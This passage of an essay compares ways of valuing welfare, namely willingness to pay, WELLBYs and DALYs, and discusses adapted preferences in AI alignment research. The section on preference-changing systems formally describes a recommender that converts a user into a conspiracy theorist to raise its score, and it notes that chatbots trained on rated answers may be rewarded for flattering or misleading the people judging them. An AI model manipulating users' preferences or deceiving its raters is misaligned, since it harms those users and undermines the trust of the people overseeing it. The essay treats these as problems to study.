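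The experiment is better evidence about poverty than about low expectations. There is suggestive evidence that richer households were willing to pay more. If people undervalued clean water because they had never had it, trying it should have made them want it more. But households given a one-time gift of 100 litres went back to ordering almost none. The gift was less than two weeks' drinking water for an average family, though, and may have been too little to change anyone's idea of what is normal.

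The gap between the villagers' willingness to pay for the water supply (Rs 132) and their willingness to accept compensation for losing it (Rs 420) may also lead an analyst to preserve whichever arrangement exists, even if nobody's preferences have adapted to it. If the supply costs Rs 300 per household, an analyst who uses willingness to pay will not introduce it. If the villagers already have a right to the water and the analyst uses willingness to accept, he will not take it away.

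Burlig and colleagues doubt that the endowment effect explains the gap, because the households had no stock of water to part with. They think a more likely reason is that clean water has no good substitute, so money cannot easily make up for losing it. They suggest using willingness to accept where the state treats clean water as a right, as India's constitution does. This is sensible, but it requires analysts to know what people are entitled to before measuring how much they want it. Nussbaum made a similar point about using preferences to choose a constitution.

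### Valuing policies by life satisfaction or health

Governments can also ask how satisfied people are with their lives. The British Treasury's 2021 guidance on wellbeing appraisal uses a unit called the WELLBY, a one-point change on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction for one person for one year. The guidance values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices. If better water raised the satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.1 points for a year, the gain would be 100 WELLBYs, or £1.3 million. The figure is the same whether those people are rich or poor, so this method avoids the first problem with willingness to pay.

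The WELLBY does not avoid the problem of low expectations. If the gain faded by 60 per cent, as it did for the Latin American families who got new houses, a later year of better water would be worth only £520,000, although the water would be just as clean. The mother who thinks illness is normal may also already rate her life at 7, which leaves little room for improvement. Hedonists who reject life satisfaction as a measure of happiness will also reject the WELLBY.

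A third method is to count health directly. Burlig and colleagues estimate that free delivery would cost between $71 and $226 for each disability-adjusted life year it saved, which compares well with the usual standards for health programmes. Disability-adjusted life years combine years of life lost to early death with years lived in poor health. With this method, the official doesn't need to know what the mother expects or how content she is, but he has to assume that health is worth having whether or not people ask for it. To compare water with schooling or a say in the household, he needs similar assumptions about those too.

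### Learning preferences from choices

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, also need a measurable objective. Many of them have chosen preferences. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common way to infer preferences from behaviour. It assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they expect to be best. The probability that someone chooses option c is

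P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

where EU(c) is the expected utility of c and β is a measure of how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she hardly ever makes a mistake.

Suppose Meera, the brick-kiln worker, looks for jobs through an app. She values a supervisor's job at 10 and more kiln work at 4, but thinks she has only a one-in-ten chance of getting the supervisor's job. The expected utility of applying for it is 1, compared with 4 for kiln work. If β is 1, she is e³, or about 20, times as likely to apply for kiln work. A system that assumes she could have either job will infer that she values kiln work 3 units more than the supervisor's job, when she actually values it 6 units less. It will then show her more kiln work, which will give her even less reason to think she could be a supervisor.

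Better assumptions about what Meera believes could correct this mistake, but they are hard to check from behaviour alone. Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that many different sets of preferences are consistent with the same choices. People also seldom face some of the most important choices, such as those in emergencies, so a system has little evidence of what they would want in them.

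Gabriel has three further objections to aligning AI with revealed preferences, which apply even if the system infers those preferences correctly. People want things that harm them, they want to control or hurt others, and their preferences adapt to their circumstances. He cites Sen on the last point and warns that an AI acting on adapted preferences could rely on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

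Gabriel does not think using informed preferences solves the problem, since a fully informed person may still want to harm herself or others. A system could instead promote people's interests, such as health, education and self-respect. He prefers this, partly because people disagree less about the main elements of a good life than about what it is rational to want. But this approach does not settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's, or when it is wrong for someone to pursue her own. For example, stealing might benefit a person, but it would still be wrong for her assistant to help.

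He therefore favours aligning AI with moral principles that can combine people's instructions and interests with rights and justice. People disagree about morality, so he thinks the task is to find a fair way to choose principles they could accept, without first proving which moral theory is true. Nussbaum hopes for similar agreement on her list of capabilities.

### Roles, values and aspirations

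Tan and colleagues reject preference satisfaction as the goal even for a system that serves one person. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change with time and context. They would instead align each system with standards suited to its social role, and everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. For example, a general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would.

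The app could follow this advice by acting as a good employment adviser. Such an adviser would tell Meera about the supervisor's job if she were qualified, even if she had never asked, and let her decide. But custom also shapes what people expect of an adviser. If everyone in a village thinks a good adviser finds women work suitable for women, negotiation may build that custom into the system. Women who expect little may also ask for little. The proposal works best if people who know about other arrangements take part.

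Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the criticism to corrected preferences. Economists may exclude choices driven by addiction, or ask what someone would want with full information. The paper argues that deciding what counts as addiction or full information requires ideas about flourishing from outside the theory. Nussbaum made the same criticism of Harsanyi and Brandt. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would record why people want things and how their values support one another. A system could then distinguish a person's wish for friendship from her habit of scrolling through a social network, which look alike if the system records only her time online.

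This would help when someone's behaviour conflicts with her values. It would help less if she has learned to value her subordinate position and can give reasons for it, as Meera can for handing over her wages. Edelman and colleagues hope that their models will distinguish a change of values that a person would endorse from one caused by pressure or manipulation, but they admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical. The criticism of preferences also comes from a fairly small group, since Tan co-wrote both papers and Gabriel co-wrote the second.

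In *Position*, a short workshop paper, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that AI should follow people's aspirations instead of the preferences they reveal. People say they want accurate and honest answers, but they often reward flattery when they rate answers. Kazeev and Phan would therefore require every system to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, whatever the local majority prefers. Within these requirements, a system could adapt to differences in manners, culture and legitimate values. They also object to choosing standards by negotiation alone, because people who accept corruption or discrimination may agree on standards that allow it.

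Kazeev and Phan's example of adaptation is *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get jobs and services. In surveys, about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting jobs this way was common. Kazeev and Phan call such preferences rational adaptations to bad institutions, and argue that an AI that helped people act on them would entrench those institutions. This is plausible, but the survey answers do not show that people prefer *wasta*. Someone may use her uncle's connections because everyone else uses theirs, and still wish employers hired on merit. The answers about bribery are better evidence of adapted preferences, since fewer than half of the people in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe at work is never justifiable.

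The floor also protects less against low expectations than it may seem to. Kazeev and Phan say that a competent system should judge its advice by results, but that the user's goals determine which results count. If Meera asks how to hide a wage rise from herself by having it paid to her husband, a competent, accurate, honest and lawful assistant can help her do it. The floor doesn't include equality or independence, so a system that told her about her rights would be following a further principle.

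The best defence of preference-based targets is that someone has to choose these principles. Kazeev and Phan consider the argument that counting preferences lets everyone take part, whereas principles that experts write without consulting the public lack democratic legitimacy. They reply that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that in practice "human preferences" means the preferences of whoever a company happened to pay to rate its system's answers. A defender of preferences can accept the second point and ask companies to consult more people. On the first point, small groups with power have supported discrimination too, and the women it harms may find it easier to outvote a majority of men than to persuade a company.

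This is a good reason to give people a say in the rules that AI systems follow, and to let them refuse a system's help. Gabriel also acknowledges that revealed preferences have practical advantages, since a system can observe what people do and respond at once. But neither point shows that people are better off whenever a system gives them what they want. A preference utilitarian needs that claim, but someone can distrust AI companies without accepting it.

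### Systems that change the preferences they serve

An app that shows Meera only kiln work may lower her hopes, although nobody designed it to. A system meant to satisfy preferences can also score better on its own measure by making them easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts step by step. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score.

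Carroll and colleagues add the person's own state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same step can get a different score when she changes her mind. The probabilities of what happens next are

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which means that the system's action can affect both the next state of the world and the next state of her mind. If no policy is best according to every state of mind she could reach, someone has to decide which of them should count.

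In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first dislikes them and gives the first one a score of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later one +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the total after n steps is

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

so a system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him whenever it looks more than two steps ahead.

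The table shows eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, and what each recommends if Bob is not yet a conspiracy theorist.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those Bob has at each step | Convert him |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Convert him |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | Do nothing |
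| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | All those he could have; no policy may be worse than doing nothing by any of them | Do nothing |

Five of the objectives protect Bob, but some do so only because of the preferences he starts with. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, a system that follows his initial preferences will keep him one. If he changes his mind by chance, the system will try to change it back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining the system on his current preferences may not help, because he will say he wants to stay as he is.

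A system that follows initial preferences can also change people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Such a system will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

Limiting a system to looking one step ahead does not reliably prevent harmful influence either. Clickbait headlines get more attention at first but later make people trust a website less, so a short-sighted system will use them and a far-sighted one may not. But for a simple class of cases, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system following real-time preferences will change them if it looks far enough ahead and the change raises its average score per step. If converting someone lowers the score by 100 points once and then raises it by half a point at every step, the total gain exceeds the loss after 200 steps.

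These results concern ideal systems in simple models, but Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods roughly match some of the objectives. Training recommender systems on clicks resembles optimising the real-time objective. Chatbots are usually trained by having people compare finished answers, which resembles optimising the final objective and may reward a chatbot for flattering or misleading the people judging it. Some evidence also suggests that software affects what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment before the 2018 American election in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being, so their earlier use of it was evidently not a reliable sign of what made them happiest.

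Doing nothing seems right for Bob, but the same numbers can describe a very different case. Suppose a girl has learned that school is not for her. She would rate her first lesson −100 but, once she had started, every later one +100. The five objectives that leave Bob alone also leave her out of school, and the two that would teach her would also convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make influence seem desirable, so the numbers alone may not be enough to determine what the system should do.

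ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight because it rejects a policy if the person would object to it in any state of mind she could reach. It can still allow a reform that she would favour both before and after it happened. If Baber is right that most deprived people already want clean water and better pay, a system using ParetoUD could help them get both. It could not help the schoolgirl unless some part of what it offered appealed to her from the start.

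### Limiting how far preferences may move

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems cannot avoid influencing preferences, so designers should govern how the influence works. In their proposal, a system tries to increase a person's well-being within five limits:

- It must not set her immediate wants too much against her longer-term goals and values.
- She must be able to endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
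- It must not move her preferences too far or too fast.
- It must not add to the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second limit gives little protection by itself, because a converted Bob will look back on his conversion with approval. The third compares the preferences a person would have at time t with the system and under some other policy. If Δ(t) is the distance between them, the designer requires

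Δ(t) ≤ δ

for every t, and also limits the total over time. Suppose that the girl's wish for schooling is 2 on a scale of 0 to 10 and would stay there without the system. If the system would raise it to 8, the distance is 6, and a limit of 3 forbids this. Kanwal and Tran allow designers to use a different comparison in education, such as what a human tutor would do. If a tutor would have raised her wish to 7, the distance is only 1, and the system may go ahead.

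The judgement therefore depends on what the system is compared with. Kanwal and Tran say that comparing a system's effects with those of no intervention is a good way to limit manipulation, but they admit that it does not work when a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. They conclude that designers must say openly which changes in preferences count as improvements. Limits on manipulation can still be useful, because they can stop a system from using deception or pressure, even to bring about a good change.

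### Mixing preferences with happiness

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, has considered a system that counts both preferences and happiness. If Up measures how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences and Uh measures her pleasure, the system maximises

U(q) = qUp + (1 − q)Uh

where q is a number between 0 and 1. If q is 0, the system cares only about pleasure. Armstrong thinks that this would clearly be a disaster, because people would be happy but what they wanted would no longer affect what happened to them. If q is 1, it cares only about preferences, and people might get everything they chose and still be miserable. He mentions forms of depression in which someone is miserable but unwilling to change. People usually want to be happy, which gives them some protection, but he doubts that this is always enough.

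Armstrong thinks that values of q between 5 and 95 per cent would lead to very different futures, none of them terrible. The wife whose husband once had an affair shows how much the choice can matter. On the earlier scale, her preference for the truth was worth 0.4 and the deception 0. Dividing her happiness by 10 gives 0.5 if she knows and 0.8 if she does not. The system tells her the truth if

0.4q + 0.5(1 − q) > 0.8(1 − q)

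which is true when q is more than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Both answers lie well within Armstrong's range, and he would presumably say that she could live tolerably with either.

The numbers depend on how the designer puts pleasure and preference on a common scale. Doubling every figure for happiness would make the system keep the secret until q reached 60 per cent. The problem is worse when one scale has an extreme value. People can probably suffer more intensely than they can enjoy themselves, so a scale that runs from the worst agony to the greatest pleasure may treat ordinary sadness and contentment as almost the same. The system would then protect people from agony but do little about mild unhappiness.

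A preference utilitarian may object that a future people would hate can't be the one that satisfies their preferences. That is plausible for informed preferences about a whole life, but less so for the day-to-day choices of someone with depression, which are the kind of preference Armstrong has in mind.

The mixture helps people who want something other than what would make them happier. For instance, it would give the system a reason to encourage a girl to stay at school if she wants to leave but would be happier staying. But the system will leave Kamala as she is, whatever value of q the designer chooses, because she likes her life and wants no money of her own.
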